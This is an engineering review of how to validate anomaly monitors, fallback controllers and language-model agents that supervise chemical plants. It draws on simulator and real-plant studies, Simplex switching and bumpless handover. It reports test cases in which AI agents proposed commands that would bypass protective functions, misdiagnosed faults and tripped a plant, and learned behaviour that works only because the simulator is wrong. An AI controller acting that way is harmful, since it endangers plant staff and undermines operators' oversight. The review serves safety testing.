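Hartung and colleagues conclude that deep learning does better than classical methods on real data, but the evidence is weaker than it appears because they compare the best of 26 deep methods, chosen anew for each data set, with a single classical method. On the water data set, that classical method scored 0.433, PCA, another classical method, scored 0.463, and the best deep method scored 0.531. Averaged over the three data sets, the classical group had the highest area under the precision–recall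 curve of the six groups of methods.

### The same disturbances on a simulator and a sodium loop

The pilot plant's faults differed from the simulator's, so the drop in scores could come from the faults as well as from the plant. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, a preprint by Benjamin Blakely of Argonne National Laboratory, reduces this problem by applying the same seven attacker-style disturbances to the Tennessee Eastman simulation and to records from the real sodium loop.

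The study tested 11 detectors, including four classical and two neural ones. The table gives the share of disturbed samples that the best detector of each kind flagged at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The disturbances are from tier 2 of the four described earlier.

| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, real loop | Neural, simulator | Neural, real loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial flow oscillation | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
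| Small setpoint changes that resemble an operator's | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Control loop driven towards instability | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Coupled signals moved together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Sensors that become less precise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Replay of old readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Classical detection stayed at 1.00 on five of the seven disturbances but fell sharply on flow oscillation. The five are good evidence that some simulator results carry over. The neural detectors lost most of their detection on every disturbance they had detected well in simulation, although they did slightly better on the operator-like setpoint changes. The comparison slightly favours the classical detectors because it takes the best of four of them but the best of only two neural ones.

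Blakely compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of detectors is in the same order on both processes and −1 if every pair is reversed. With all four severity tiers pooled, tau was 0.54 at the 0.1% false-positive rate (95% interval 0.13 to 0.67), and about 22% of the pairs changed order. Restricting the comparison to tier 2 and averaging over five false-positive rates gave a tau of 0.23, which could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.16). Blakely claims a positive association but does not claim that it is statistically significant.

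Changing the disturbance reordered the detectors more than changing the process did. The median tau between rankings for two different disturbances was 0.42 on the real loop and 0.48 on the simulator, compared with 0.60 for the same disturbance on the two processes. Blakely suggests this might explain the unstable rankings on the Munich data, where each scenario had its own faults. A simulator may therefore help a plant team shortlist detectors for a particular fault, but a detector's overall ranking is a poor guide to its performance on any one fault.

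The study cannot show that simulation itself caused the drop. Its simulated process is a chemical plant and its real one is a sodium loop, so the type of process changed along with the source of the data. A simulated sodium loop might have produced the same low rates. The disturbance sizes are also based on each signal's range, so a disturbance in the same tier may be larger relative to the noise on one process than on the other. Separating these effects would require a simulator and a real plant of the same design.

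Blakely also set the alarm limits on the detectors' training data, and the test period fell within the training period, so the false-alarm rate in later operation could well be higher than 0.1%.

Some failures carried over because they follow from a detector's formula. One classical detector scores how quickly each signal is changing. A constant offset does not alter the differences between later samples, and on the disturbance that adds such an offset, the detector performed at chance in all four tiers on the real loop and within 0.001 of chance in the three milder tiers on the simulator. In the simulator's fourth tier it did worse than chance, which Blakely does not explain. If a detector's formula causes a miss in simulation, a team can expect the same miss on the plant. A successful detection is less certain to carry over, because it also depends on the plant's noise and dynamics.

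### Real data that teams can use as a check

The *NoBOOM* collection of real process data (Wagner, Hartung and colleagues, 2025) includes labelled data from a running process at the chemical company BASF, along with data from laboratory and pilot plants. The BASF data can show how a monitor handles an industrial plant's noise and routine operation, but an outside team would struggle to build a matching simulator because BASF withheld some details of its process.

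The 119 laboratory distillation experiments by Arweiler and colleagues come with much more documentation. Forty are normal runs and 79 contain anomalies. The records cover 18 sensors and 13 actuators every second, for one to eight hours a run. The team caused the anomalies by changing actuator settings, corrupting sensor signals, or adding and removing substances, such as a foaming agent or nitrogen.

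The labels divide each disturbance into three phases. In the blind phase, the cause is present but has no visible effect on the readings. The anomalous phase runs from the first visible effect until the team removes the cause, and the recovery phase lasts until the readings return to normal. These phases help to interpret a late alarm. If the blind phase lasts five minutes and the alarm comes seven minutes after the fault starts, the monitor needed only two minutes of visible evidence. The plant has still lost seven minutes of response time, so the deadline should run from the start of the fault. An expert judged by eye when each effect became visible, so small differences in the time from visible effect to alarm mean little.

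Arweiler and colleagues obtained poor results on these data, but more training data might improve the scores. They trained the detectors on 1,000 time steps from each normal run they used. If those steps were consecutive, they cover only about 17 minutes of a batch process that changes from start to finish.

*Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset* (Werner, Arweiler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best data for isolating the effect of simulation. The researchers simulated the same laboratory plant and published both real and simulated data for 115 of the experiments. A team could fit a monitor to the simulated normal runs, test it on the real and simulated versions of each anomaly, and compare the detection delays. Both versions would involve the same type of process, unlike in the Argonne study.

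Detectors can also score well on real equipment. *AICrit* (2023) reports that a detector at a working water-treatment testbed in Singapore caught 23 of 27 attacks, in which teams manipulated valves, pumps and sensor readings. The paper's headline rate of 95.83% equals 23 out of 24, so it appears to leave out three attacks. Two of the missed attacks had no effect on the process, for instance because the targeted valve was already closed. In another, the attackers first disabled the database that supplied the detector with readings. A plant should count this as a miss unless a separate alarm reports the loss of data.

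### Where the mismatch comes from

Hartung and colleagues put sensor noise at roughly 0.1% in the Tennessee Eastman data and 0.5–2% on the pilot plant, which is 5 to 20 times higher. The two thermometers from the PCA example show how much less than that can matter. Suppose one of them drifts by 1.5 standard deviations, as before, but the random difference between the two is twice as large on the real column as in the simulation:

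| Situation | Q limit | False alarms a day | Samples flagged after the drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated noise | 1.08 | 3 | 53% |
| Doubled noise, same limit | 1.08 | about 290 | 52% |
| Doubled noise, limit reset | 4.33 | 3 | 5% |

The team cannot both keep the detection and stay within the alarm budget. Real sensors also drift slowly between calibrations, which never happens in a simulator with perfectly calibrated instruments.

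**Unmodelled dynamics** are process behaviour that the equations leave out. Werner and colleagues began with a distillation model that had no vessel between the condenser and the column to collect condensed liquid. Adding one substantially improved the match with the experiments. They also had to multiply the heat capacity of the column's packing and walls by 2.5 to fit the calibration run. Their model does not include the plant's pressure controller, and after a pressure disturbance, the simulated recovery differed from the real one. A monitor trained on the simulated recovery might flag the real one as a new fault.

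**Ageing** moves the plant away from the conditions at calibration. In the acetone plant, if fouling reduces the condenser's heat-transfer capacity by 15%, the cooling valve must open to about 71% instead of 60% to provide the same cooling at the same temperature difference. A monitor fitted to the clean condenser may alarm every day. Fouling also reduces the safety margin. After the loss of cooling described earlier, a fully open valve gives about 28% of the usual cooling instead of 33%, so the monitor has less time to detect the fault. Maintenance can change the readings suddenly. Before the exercise in Singapore, staff had recalibrated sensors and added valves, and *AICrit*'s developers retrained the detector to avoid false alarms.

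**Operator actions** are hard to simulate because they depend on the day's work as much as on the process. Operators take samples, switch pumps, put loops into manual control and sometimes make mistakes. At the laboratory plant, Arweiler and colleagues drew liquid samples about every 20 minutes. Hartung and colleagues say some normal operation on the Munich plant would also look anomalous to an outsider. A simulation that leaves out sampling and pump changes cannot show whether the monitor would raise false alarms about them.

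**Start-up and shutdown** are missing from nearly all of this evidence. Hartung and colleagues removed these phases before their analysis, and Werner and colleagues did not simulate them. Arweiler and colleagues recorded them but labelled anomalies only during operation. The labelled segments of the Argonne loop's record contain neither phase. Blakely expects that methods able to learn different operating regimes might outperform the classical ones on plants that are often in transition, but could not test this with the data. Operators who want a monitor active during start-up therefore have to produce their own evidence.

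**Unmeasured fault physics** is the hardest gap to close. Engineers can calculate what happens when a heater's power falls because the model includes the heater, but they may have no equation for how foam forms and spreads up a column. Werner and colleagues could simulate only 36 of the 71 confirmed anomalies in the laboratory data. They left out sensor noise and drift, as well as foaming, which changes the flow of liquid and vapour in ways the model does not cover. The faults a simulator can reproduce therefore do not represent the full range of faults a plant can have. If the hazard analysis lists a fault that nobody can simulate credibly, the validation report should list it as untested.

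### When the controller and the test share a simulator

If testers run the monitor in the same simulator that the developers used to train the AI controller, any error in that simulator affects both, and the test cannot reveal it.

Suppose the real condenser has 15% less capacity than the simulated one. During training in the simulator, the controller learns that it can raise throughput until the cooling valve is 90% open. When testers run the monitor in the same simulator, the valve settles at 90% and the pressure stays steady. On the real plant, the same throughput would need the valve to be 106% open (0.90 ÷ 0.85). The valve reaches its limit and the pressure rises, even though no equipment has failed. The testers never ran this condition, so they do not know whether the monitor would detect it in time.

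Simulator errors are more dangerous when the controller is trained by trial and error, because it keeps any behaviour the simulation rewards, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. Fitting the monitor in the same simulator increases the danger, because the monitor then learns the same false relation between throughput and valve opening that the controller relies on.

A second simulator can break this link if it uses different equations and calibration data, ideally from a different team. Two copies of one model with different random seeds are not independent. If a second simulator costs too much, the team should at least withhold some plant records from the developers of both the controller and the monitor, and use those records only for the final check.

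Tests on a digital twin, usually a simulation that engineers keep matched to one particular plant, can also give overly optimistic results. Some monitors contain such a model and raise an alarm when the plant departs from its predictions. If testers use the same model as the virtual plant, the monitor's only prediction errors come from the noise the testers added.

If 200 kmol/h of liquid enters a reflux drum and the simulator exactly matches the monitor's internal model, the residual of the drum's material balance stays near zero until a leak begins, so even a leak of 2 kmol/h may be easy to detect. On the plant, a flow meter that reads 2% high adds a constant error of 4 kmol/h. An alarm limit of 2 kmol/h would then keep the monitor in alarm all the time, while a limit above 4 kmol/h would miss the small leak. Testers should therefore give the virtual plant different parameters from the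 monitor's internal model and include realistic meter errors.

### Comparing the simulator with the plant

Before relying on a campaign's results, the team should compare the simulator's output with data from step tests and past incidents. In a step test, engineers make a small, agreed change to a setpoint or valve on the real plant and record the response. They should set some tests aside before calibrating the simulator, because it can fit the data used to calibrate it and still predict new data badly.

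Werner and colleagues calibrated their simulator on one normal run, then used it to predict the others without readjusting the plant's parameters. The predictions followed the main trends even at quite different heating rates. However, they were not fully independent of the runs they predicted, because the team used each run's measured pressure drop and reflux ratio. A plant team predicting a fault in advance will not have those measurements.

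ASME, the American engineering society, gives a way to judge the size of a disagreement in V&V 20, its validation standard for fluid dynamics and heat transfer. The comparison error is the simulated value S minus the measured value D, and three sources contribute to its uncertainty:

$$E = S - D, \qquad u_{\text{val}} = \sqrt{u_{\text{num}}^2 + u_{\text{input}}^2 + u_D^2}$$

Here u_num is the uncertainty from the numerical solution, u_input is the uncertainty from the simulation's inputs, and u_D is the uncertainty of the measurement. The model's own error probably lies within about 2u_val of E.

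Suppose engineers close the hydrogen vent slightly and measure how fast the reactor pressure rises. Scaled up to the full fault, the rate is 0.050 bar a minute in the simulator and 0.060 in the plant, so E is −0.010. If the three uncertainties are 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.002, u_val is about 0.0036, and the true rate probably lies between 0.053 and 0.067 bar a minute. Starting from 3.0 bar, the reactor would then reach its trip in 15 to 19 minutes instead of the simulated 20. After allowing 8 minutes for takeover and process response, the monitor has 7 to 11 minutes to detect the fault instead of 12, so the team should judge it against the 7-minute limit.

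Scaling up the response to a small step assumes that the process responds in proportion, which may not hold in a serious fault. Testers can therefore use past incidents, which involved large disturbances. They start the simulator from the recorded conditions, introduce the known cause and compare the order of the alarms, the time to the trip and the readings in between with the record. A useful case is one of the laboratory experiments by Arweiler and colleagues, in which a cooling-water fault caused the vessel at the bottom of the column to run dry and forced a shutdown. Testers can check only one path to a shutdown with each incident, so a good match does not validate the simulator for other faults.

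The team can also compare the simulator with the plant by fitting the monitor to simulated normal data and running it on the plant's normal records. If it flags 40% of them instead of 1%, the simulator and the plant differ in something the monitor measures, and the readings that contribute most to Q indicate where. This check can reveal differences that a comparison of averages would miss, as it did when Chen and colleagues compared two versions of the Tennessee Eastman model.

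### Repeating the campaign on altered simulators

Even a well-calibrated simulator has parameters that engineers know only within a range. In ensemble testing, engineers run the same faults on several versions of the simulator, each with different plausible values for these parameters. They should set the ranges from measurements, maintenance records or expert judgement before they see the results.

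Suppose the requirement is a miss rate below 5%, and the plan allows one miss in 93 runs. The results below are invented. In each version, the testers recalculate the permitted delay from that version's own pressure rise:

| Version of the simulator | Misses in 93 runs | False alarms a day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As calibrated | 0 | 2 | Pass |
| Pressure rises 30% faster | 1 | 2 | Pass |
| Condenser capacity 15% lower | 1 | 3 | Pass |
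| Sensor noise doubled | 0 | 41 | Fail: too many false alarms |
| Vent valve sticks until the command changes by 2 percentage points | 9 | 2 | Fail: too many misses |

The monitor should pass in every simulator version that the team cannot rule out, because the real plant is one plant, not an average of five. If the real valve sticks, the relevant result is 9 misses in 93 runs, or almost 10%. The testers should not add the runs from all five versions together, because the total of 11 misses in 465 runs, or 2.4%, would appear to support a miss rate below 5%.

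The failures also show what to measure next. Recording the sensors during steady operation would establish the noise level. A valve test would show how far the command must change before the vent moves. If it must change by 0.5 percentage points, the testers can replace the 2-point version with a more realistic one and run it on new seeds.

The computing time is usually manageable. At the Tennessee Eastman simulator's speed, the earlier campaign of 3,325 runs would take about 17 hours on 20 versions. With a slow language-model controller, the team would have to test a smaller set of faults, such as those closest to the deadline.

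Changing a simulator's parameters does not add missing equations. If the simulator assumes that the liquid and vapour in a vessel have the same temperature, every version of it will too. The ensemble should include at least one model with a different structure wherever a simplification affects a signal that the monitor uses. If the developers trained the AI controller on a range of altered simulators, the test should also go beyond that range, because the controller has already learned to handle the conditions within it.

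### Resetting the limits on plant data

The team should set the alarm limits using the real plant's normal data, which it can collect in shadow operation, when the monitor runs but cannot act. The team sets the limits on data from one period and counts false alarms in a later one. As with any refit, an engineer should first confirm that both periods were normal.

A higher limit lowers the detection rate, as the thermometer example shows, so the team has to score the fault runs again at the new limit. A report that combined the plant's false-alarm rate with the old simulated detection rate would mix results from two different limits and overstate how many faults the monitor detects.

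For the new scores, testers need to add the plant's noise to the simulated readings. One method is to take a stretch of steady plant data, subtract each signal's slow movement and add what remains to the simulation. Testers should use the same stretch of time for every sensor to preserve noise that several sensors share. In a closed loop, they must add the noise while the simulation runs, so that the controller also responds to it. They should add noise to the altered simulators in the same way.

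### Recording how credible the simulator is

Engineering standards on simulation can help a team present this evidence and find gaps in it. NASA developed NASA-STD-7009, its standard for models and simulations, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. It includes a scale from 0 to 4 for rating several aspects of a simulation's credibility. Five of them fit a virtual plant well:

| Aspect | Evidence for a virtual plant |
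|---|---|
| Verification: does the program solve its equations correctly? | Material balances and runs with shorter time steps |
| Validation: do the results match the real system? | Step tests and incidents that played no part in calibration |
| Input pedigree: where do the inputs come from? | Sources for the throughputs, feeds, disturbances and fault sizes |
| Uncertainty: how far could the results be wrong? | Parameter ranges, u_val and the bounds on the miss rate |
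| Robustness: how much do the results change with the assumptions? | Results from each altered simulator |

A team should not average these ratings, because excellent verification cannot make up for missing validation.

The amount of evidence needed for a simulator's accuracy should depend on how the plant will use its results. ASME's V&V 40, a standard for computer models of medical devices, bases the required credibility on how much a decision relies on the model and what happens if the decision is wrong. The same reasoning works for a plant. If a monitor only advises an operator and the team also has months of plant data, a modest simulator may be enough. If the monitor will automatically take control from an AI controller, and simulation is the only evidence that it detects a dangerous fault, the team needs to validate the simulator much more thoroughly for that fault.

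Neither standard deals specifically with anomaly monitors or sets a pass mark for one. Each rating also applies only to a particular use. A simulator may be credible for a slow transmitter drift at full throughput but not validated for a foaming column. The team should therefore rate the simulator separately for each group of faults and record each rating next to the detection rate it supports.

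## Testing what happens after the alarm

Even when a monitor raises its alarm on time, the plant can still trip if the response is too late, wrong or ineffective. A fault run should therefore continue until the plant settles into an end state. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each scenario for at least two hours, and for at least one hour after the last fault ended.

The end state may be normal operation, stable operation at lower output, an orderly shutdown or a trip. The requirement should state which of these pass for each fault. If a pump fails and its standby works, normal operation might be the only pass. An orderly shutdown may be the best possible result when a condenser has lost most of its cooling.

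### Matching the response to the fault

| Response | Suits | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Alert the operator | Slow faults that need judgement | The fault develops within minutes, or many alarms arrive together |
| Switch to a conventional controller | Faults in the AI controller | The fault is in a sensor or valve that both controllers use |
| Hold the last safe setpoint | Bad setpoints from an AI supervisor | Conditions change, or the plant had already drifted before the alarm |
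| Shut down in an orderly way | Faults that no action can correct | The alarm comes too late to finish before the trip |
| Let another AI agent correct the fault | Faults with a known remedy, such as a standby pump | The agent misjudges the cause, takes too long or acts on a false alarm |

A good alarm can still lead to a useless response, as with the pressure transmitter that reads 1.2 bar low. If an AI controller sets the hydrogen vent, the obvious response of returning the vent to the ordinary pressure loop doesn't prevent the reactor from tripping, because that loop reads the same transmitter and also closes the vent. Holding the setpoint at 3.0 bar fails for the same reason.

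Freezing the vent at its pre-fault opening would work for a while. If the vent flow is proportional to opening times pressure, as in the earlier drift example, the true pressure stays near 3.0 bar until production changes. Making 10% more hydrogen would raise it to 3.3 bar. In the drift example, though, the vent has closed to 86% of its normal opening after ten hours and the true pressure is 3.5 bar. Freezing the vent then would keep the pressure there.

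Testers should run every listed fault with every response the plant might use. Ten faults and five responses make 50 combinations. Testers should also run each response after a false alarm in a healthy plant, which brings the total to 55 combinations, or 550 runs at ten seeds each.

### When the fallback can still recover

In the Simplex architecture, a decision module switches control between a high-performance controller without safety guarantees and a simple safe controller. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test complex new controllers safely on safety-critical systems. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module checks both the system's state and the action that the high-performance controller proposes.

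An anomaly monitor measures how unusual the plant's state is, whereas a Simplex decision module checks whether the safe controller could still recover from it. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint and operating limit. The recoverable set is a subset of the admissible states within which the safe controller can keep the system once it takes over. The module must switch to the safe controller before the system leaves the recoverable set, so a common method shrinks the set by a margin based on how fast the state can change and the time between checks.

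*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) gives the example of a rover whose safe controller simply brakes as hard as possible. A rover with speed v and maximum deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which is 10 metres at 10 metres per second and 5 metres per second squared. If the safe controller takes over at that speed when the rover is 8 metres from a wall, it can no longer prevent the collision.

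The same calculation works for the reactor's rising pressure. Suppose, as before, that an operator needs 5 minutes to take over and the process another 3 to respond. At 0.05 bar a minute, the pressure rises by 0.4 bar in those 8 minutes, so the last recoverable pressure is 3.6 bar. If the module checks every 30 seconds, the margin is another 0.025 bar. An automatic switch removes the 5 minutes:

| Takeover | Pressure rise (bar a minute) | Last recoverable pressure (bar) | Switch at (bar) |
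|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 0.05 | 3.60 | 3.575 |
| Operator | 0.10 | 3.20 | 3.15 |
| Automatic | 0.05 | 3.85 | 3.825 |
| Automatic | 0.10 | 3.70 | 3.65 |

The second row shows a problem with the design. The plant accepts pressure setpoints up to 3.4 bar, but if the pressure began to rise at 0.10 bar a minute in a reactor running normally at 3.4 bar, an operator would already be too late to prevent a trip. The team would have to lower the maximum setpoint, automate the switch or rely on the trip.

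The backup controller may also reach the limit of its output well before the plant reaches its trip limit. *Learning When to Act* (2026) sets its takeover threshold below the point at which the backup's output saturates, so that the backup still has its full range. In the acetone plant, the column-pressure loop normally keeps the cooling valve about 60% open and opens it by another 4.5 percentage points for each 0.01 bar of excess pressure. The valve is therefore fully open at about 1.09 bar, while the trip limit is 1.35 bar. If the backup takes over above 1.09 bar, it cannot open the valve any further.

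*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and only if the safe controller and the decision module run in every control cycle. If all three share a computer and its operating system crashes, that protection is lost, so testers should halt the computer in the middle of a run. They should also inject sensor and valve faults. A decision module that reads the faulty pressure transmitter would receive 2.4 bar when the true pressure is 3.6 bar, and a recoverable set calculated for healthy equipment is wrong once the hydrogen vent can open to only 20%.

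*Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a different trigger, switching to a stable baseline controller when the learner's reward crosses a threshold. Its proof assumes that the baseline controller is exponentially stable. This trigger would be risky in a plant because a controller can earn a high reward while doing its job badly, as in the hotel example.

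A virtual plant lets testers find the latest safe handover by simulating the process response instead of estimating it. They save the complete state of a fault run once a minute, including the controllers' internal values and the state of the random-number generators. They then restart the simulation from each saved state, switch to the fallback and run to the end. If every restart up to minute 7 recovers and every later one ends in a shutdown, the fallback must be in control by minute 7. The permitted detection delay is that time minus the time the takeover needs. For a fault that stops the plant in 13 minutes, this takes about a dozen short runs per seed.

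### Handing over without a jump

The ordinary controllers in the acetone plant calculate their output u from the present error and the accumulated past error:

$$u = b + K_p e + I$$

Here b is the usual output, e the setpoint minus the reading, K_p the gain and I the integral, which grows for as long as an error lasts. If the fallback starts with the wrong value of I, the valve jumps at the moment of the switch. Vyas and Mercangöz avoid this when a loop goes from manual to automatic control by setting

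$$I = u_{\text{manual}} - b - K_p e$$

where u_manual is the output just before the switch. Engineers call this bumpless transfer, and the same rule works when an AI controller hands over a valve.

Suppose an AI controller has the cooling valve 75% open, the column pressure is 1.02 bar and the fallback's setpoint is 1.00 bar. The gain is −4.5 per bar, so K_p e is 0.09. If I starts at zero, the fallback's first output is 0.60 + 0.09, or 69%, and the valve closes by 6 percentage points even though the pressure is already high. If I starts at 0.06, the first output is 75%, and the loop then opens the valve by 0.75 percentage points a minute until the pressure falls.

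A fallback that runs in the background can do worse. If the AI controller deliberately holds the column at 1.02 bar, the idle loop keeps adding up an error it cannot correct. After 41 minutes its calculated output reaches 100%, and a takeover would open the valve fully. Testers should therefore repeat the switch after the AI controller has been operating for hours.

Bumpless transfer also has a drawback when the AI controller is at fault, because the fallback starts from the bad output. Suppose the AI controller has closed the cooling valve to 30% and the pressure has reached 1.10 bar. A fallback that starts with I at zero opens the valve fully at once. A bumpless one starts at 30% and would need about 19 minutes to open it fully if the pressure stayed at 1.10 bar. The pressure would actually keep rising, which would make the valve open faster but reduce the margin to the trip. A smooth start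 suits a precautionary switch, but after a bad command it may be safer to start from a known good output and accept the jump.

More complex controllers have more internal state to set. *Data-driven stabilization of an oscillating flow with LTI controllers* (2024) notes that bumpless methods usually need a precise model of the plant, but the new controller can instead be initialised from past data. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) blends the two controllers' outputs with changing weights. Blending avoids a sudden change, but an equal mix of an incorrect output of 20% and a correct output of 100% gives 60%, which matches neither controller's output.

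*Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) tested its transfers at steady state and during a transient. A plant should do the same, since alarms tend to come when the process is changing.

### Repeated switching and the return to AI control

*Reinforcement Learning based Design of Linear Fixed Structure Controllers* (2020) points out that switching between two controllers can make a process unstable even if each controller keeps it stable on its own. Testing each controller alone would not reveal this.

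Rapid switching back and forth, known as chattering, can also wear out actuators. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) dealt with it on a laboratory pendulum, where one learned policy swings the pendulum up and another balances it. Switching limits based on a stability analysis proved too restrictive. The team then used different conditions for entering and leaving the balancing policy, so that small movements near the boundary did not cause another switch. In one run, the pendulum swung for 200 seconds without reaching the switching region. A plant test should hold a fault near the alarm limit to check for chattering, and should also check that a required switch happens.

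*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) describes a wrapper that chooses between the learned policy and the fallback at every step, while preserving the fallback's guarantee of reaching a goal. The plant's pressures and levels must also stay within limits on the way to that goal, and engineers would have to test that separately. A more cautious rule is to keep the fallback in control until an engineer has found the cause of the alarm.

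The monitor may complicate the return to AI control. If engineers fitted it to data from the AI controller, it may flag the fallback's different use of the valves as a fault and stay in alarm after the plant has recovered. Engineers then need a second fit for operation under the fallback. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) addresses a related decision, whether to deploy a trained policy or leave a conventional controller in charge. It reports a false-go rate, which is how often the procedure approves a policy it should have refused. Testers could count wrong returns to AI control in the same way.

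### Letting an AI agent correct the fault

Vyas and Mercangöz tested language-model agents as the response to an alarm in the simulated acetone plant. Their 20 scenarios contain ten single faults and ten combinations of two or three. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 ended in a plant stop. The agent could propose up to three commands at a time, such as starting a standby pump and reducing throughput. One of five checks then decided whether the commands reached the plant:

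- **No check** beyond whether the plant's interface could execute the command.
- **Language-model judge:** a second call to the same model reviewed the proposal.
- **Digital twin:** a simulation predicted the next 30 minutes and compared the result with doing nothing.
- **Rules:** a program checked the cited evidence, the hazard, the agent's authority and the operating procedure.
- **Rules and simulation:** the same rules, followed by a 30-minute prediction.

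In the first set of runs, the agent could decide again every 5 minutes while the fault lasted. In the second, only an alarm or a persistently high Q opened a decision, and only a new top-priority alarm or pump failure opened another. Diagnosis and feedback also differed between the two sets. The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios:

| Model | No check | Judge | Digital twin | Rules | Rules and simulation |
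|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

In the paper's main result, validated agents cut the stops from 18 to between 5 and 8 for three of the four models. That range comes from the second set of runs, in which the same three models had 7 stops each without validation, so most of the improvement there came from having an agent at all. Validation made a clearer difference when GPT-5 nano could intervene repeatedly and so had more opportunities to do harm.

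For Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, rules cut the stops from 13 to 7, while the judge raised them to 15. Blocking bad commands may not fully explain the reduction, because in the four scenarios with a single failed pump, the unchecked agent did nothing, whereas the agent with rules started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes. The structured form that the rules require, and the feedback after a rejection, may have prompted it to act, but Vyas and Mercangöz say their experiment cannot separate these effects. The judge may have done poorly because a model reviewing its own proposal can repeat its own mistake.

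The paper also reports savings of up to \$265,000. The runs without an agent scored \$399,000 below fault-free operation, and about 90% of that gap comes from an assumed charge of \$20,000 per stop. The dollar figures therefore mostly reflect the number of stops.

Most configurations failed in seven scenarios, three with a leaking drum and four with lost condenser cooling. In a separate analysis of the four cooling cases, no single action from a list tried in simulation kept the plant within its limits. A sequence of actions or extra equipment might still work. An orderly shutdown may have been the right response, but the agents had no command for it.

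#### What the paused clock and the perfect twin conceal

The digital twin was an exact copy of the simulated plant, down to its current state. A real twin would have wrong parameters and would have to estimate the state from noisy sensors. The simulated clock also stopped while the agent decided. This matters most for the reflux pump failure, which stops the plant after about 7 minutes. In a separate test, the monitor confirmed this fault within 2 minutes, leaving about 5 for the decision. Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B took between 5.6 and 6.8 minutes on average when the check included a simulation. With the clock running, they might well have started the standby pump too late, even though the benchmark generally counts this scenario as recoverable.

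A plant team should therefore repeat these tests in real time and with a twin whose parameters are wrong by a realistic amount. It should also run each case several times, because with a single run of each combination, a difference between 5 stops and 7 could easily be chance.

Testers should also feed the check deliberately bad proposals. Vyas and Mercangöz did this in 20 cases, and the rules blocked 12, including four attempts to bypass a protective function. A plant running the same test would need to explain every proposal that got through.

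If the agent finds no acceptable plan in time, control has to pass to a simpler fallback. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) included one and counted every run that used it as a failure, even if the plant kept running. On a simulated reactor, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. With the cooling valve stuck nearly closed, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only 4 of 10 runs, and feedback on its rejected proposals did not help it succeed in any of the other six. This scoring is right for comparing agents, but a plant should separately record whether the fallback then brought the process to a safe state, because the plant's safety depends on that outcome.

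The language model may also change after the test. In their tutorial on such agents, Vyas and colleagues recommend replaying a set of recorded faults at every model update and deciding whether to accept the update based on the check's verdicts rather than the wording of the replies.

### When the right response is to do nothing

Alhazmi tested reasoning models (language models that work through intermediate steps before they answer) as supervisors of the simulated Tennessee Eastman process. Each model ran 13 scenarios with three noise seeds each, for a total of 39 episodes. In five scenarios, ordinary control handled the disturbance and the right response was to leave the plant alone. In another five, the plant tripped unless the supervisor intervened. The last three required a change of product grade that the ordinary control loops could not achieve.

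| Supervisor | Episodes within all safety limits, out of 39 |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary control) | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 |
| Engineered advanced control | 39 |

These are strong results for models with no training on the task. They are weaker evidence for the value of reasoning, because a fixed table of rules with the same information and commands kept the plant within its limits equally well. The plant already had protective control functions that the test had left off, and turning them on was enough. Sonnet-5 at high effort was better than the rule table at diagnosis. In the 15 episodes that tripped without help, it named the true cause at some point in every one, while the table did so in only two.

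The five scenarios that needed no action are the most relevant to false alarms. Across the four model configurations, the supervisor intervened in 42 of 60 such episodes. Only one intervention did serious harm. GLM-5.2 misdiagnosed a self-correcting disturbance as a compound fault, and its changes drained a vessel until the plant tripped. Even if the 60 episodes were independent, one trip would only support a claim that the trip rate is below about 8%. An agent that acted on 70% of false alarms would also intervene needlessly about twice a day at the example budget of three false alarms a day.

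Alhazmi then removed the checks on the agent's commands, and Sonnet-5 at high effort still kept the plant within its limits in all 39 episodes, so the checks did not produce the good result. The simulation check had never rejected a command in the original runs, however, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well it would stop a dangerous one. In two of the three trips across all models, the supervisor harmed the plant through a series of commands that were each acceptable alone, so testers should judge the whole sequence by the state in which it leaves the plant.

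The agent's response also depends on the information it receives. In one scenario, Sonnet-5 left the product 13.6 percentage points off its target grade in all three runs. When the summary of plant data stated the deviation explicitly, Sonnet-5 corrected the grade every time. Testers should check that the summary shows each listed fault before they blame the model.

The study did not compare the models with human operators. It counted an orderly shutdown as a failure, which was reasonable because every scenario was recoverable. A plant whose fault list includes an unrecoverable loss of cooling needs a different rule for scoring shutdowns.

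### Testing the operator's response

The test has to include operators if the response to an alarm depends on them. BIC Magazine describes a simulated control room that Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi is developing with US government funding and a training simulator from Honeywell. Researchers plan to use it to study how workload, screen design and alarm presentation affect operators' decisions. The article gives no response times or success rates, so a plant still has to measure its own.

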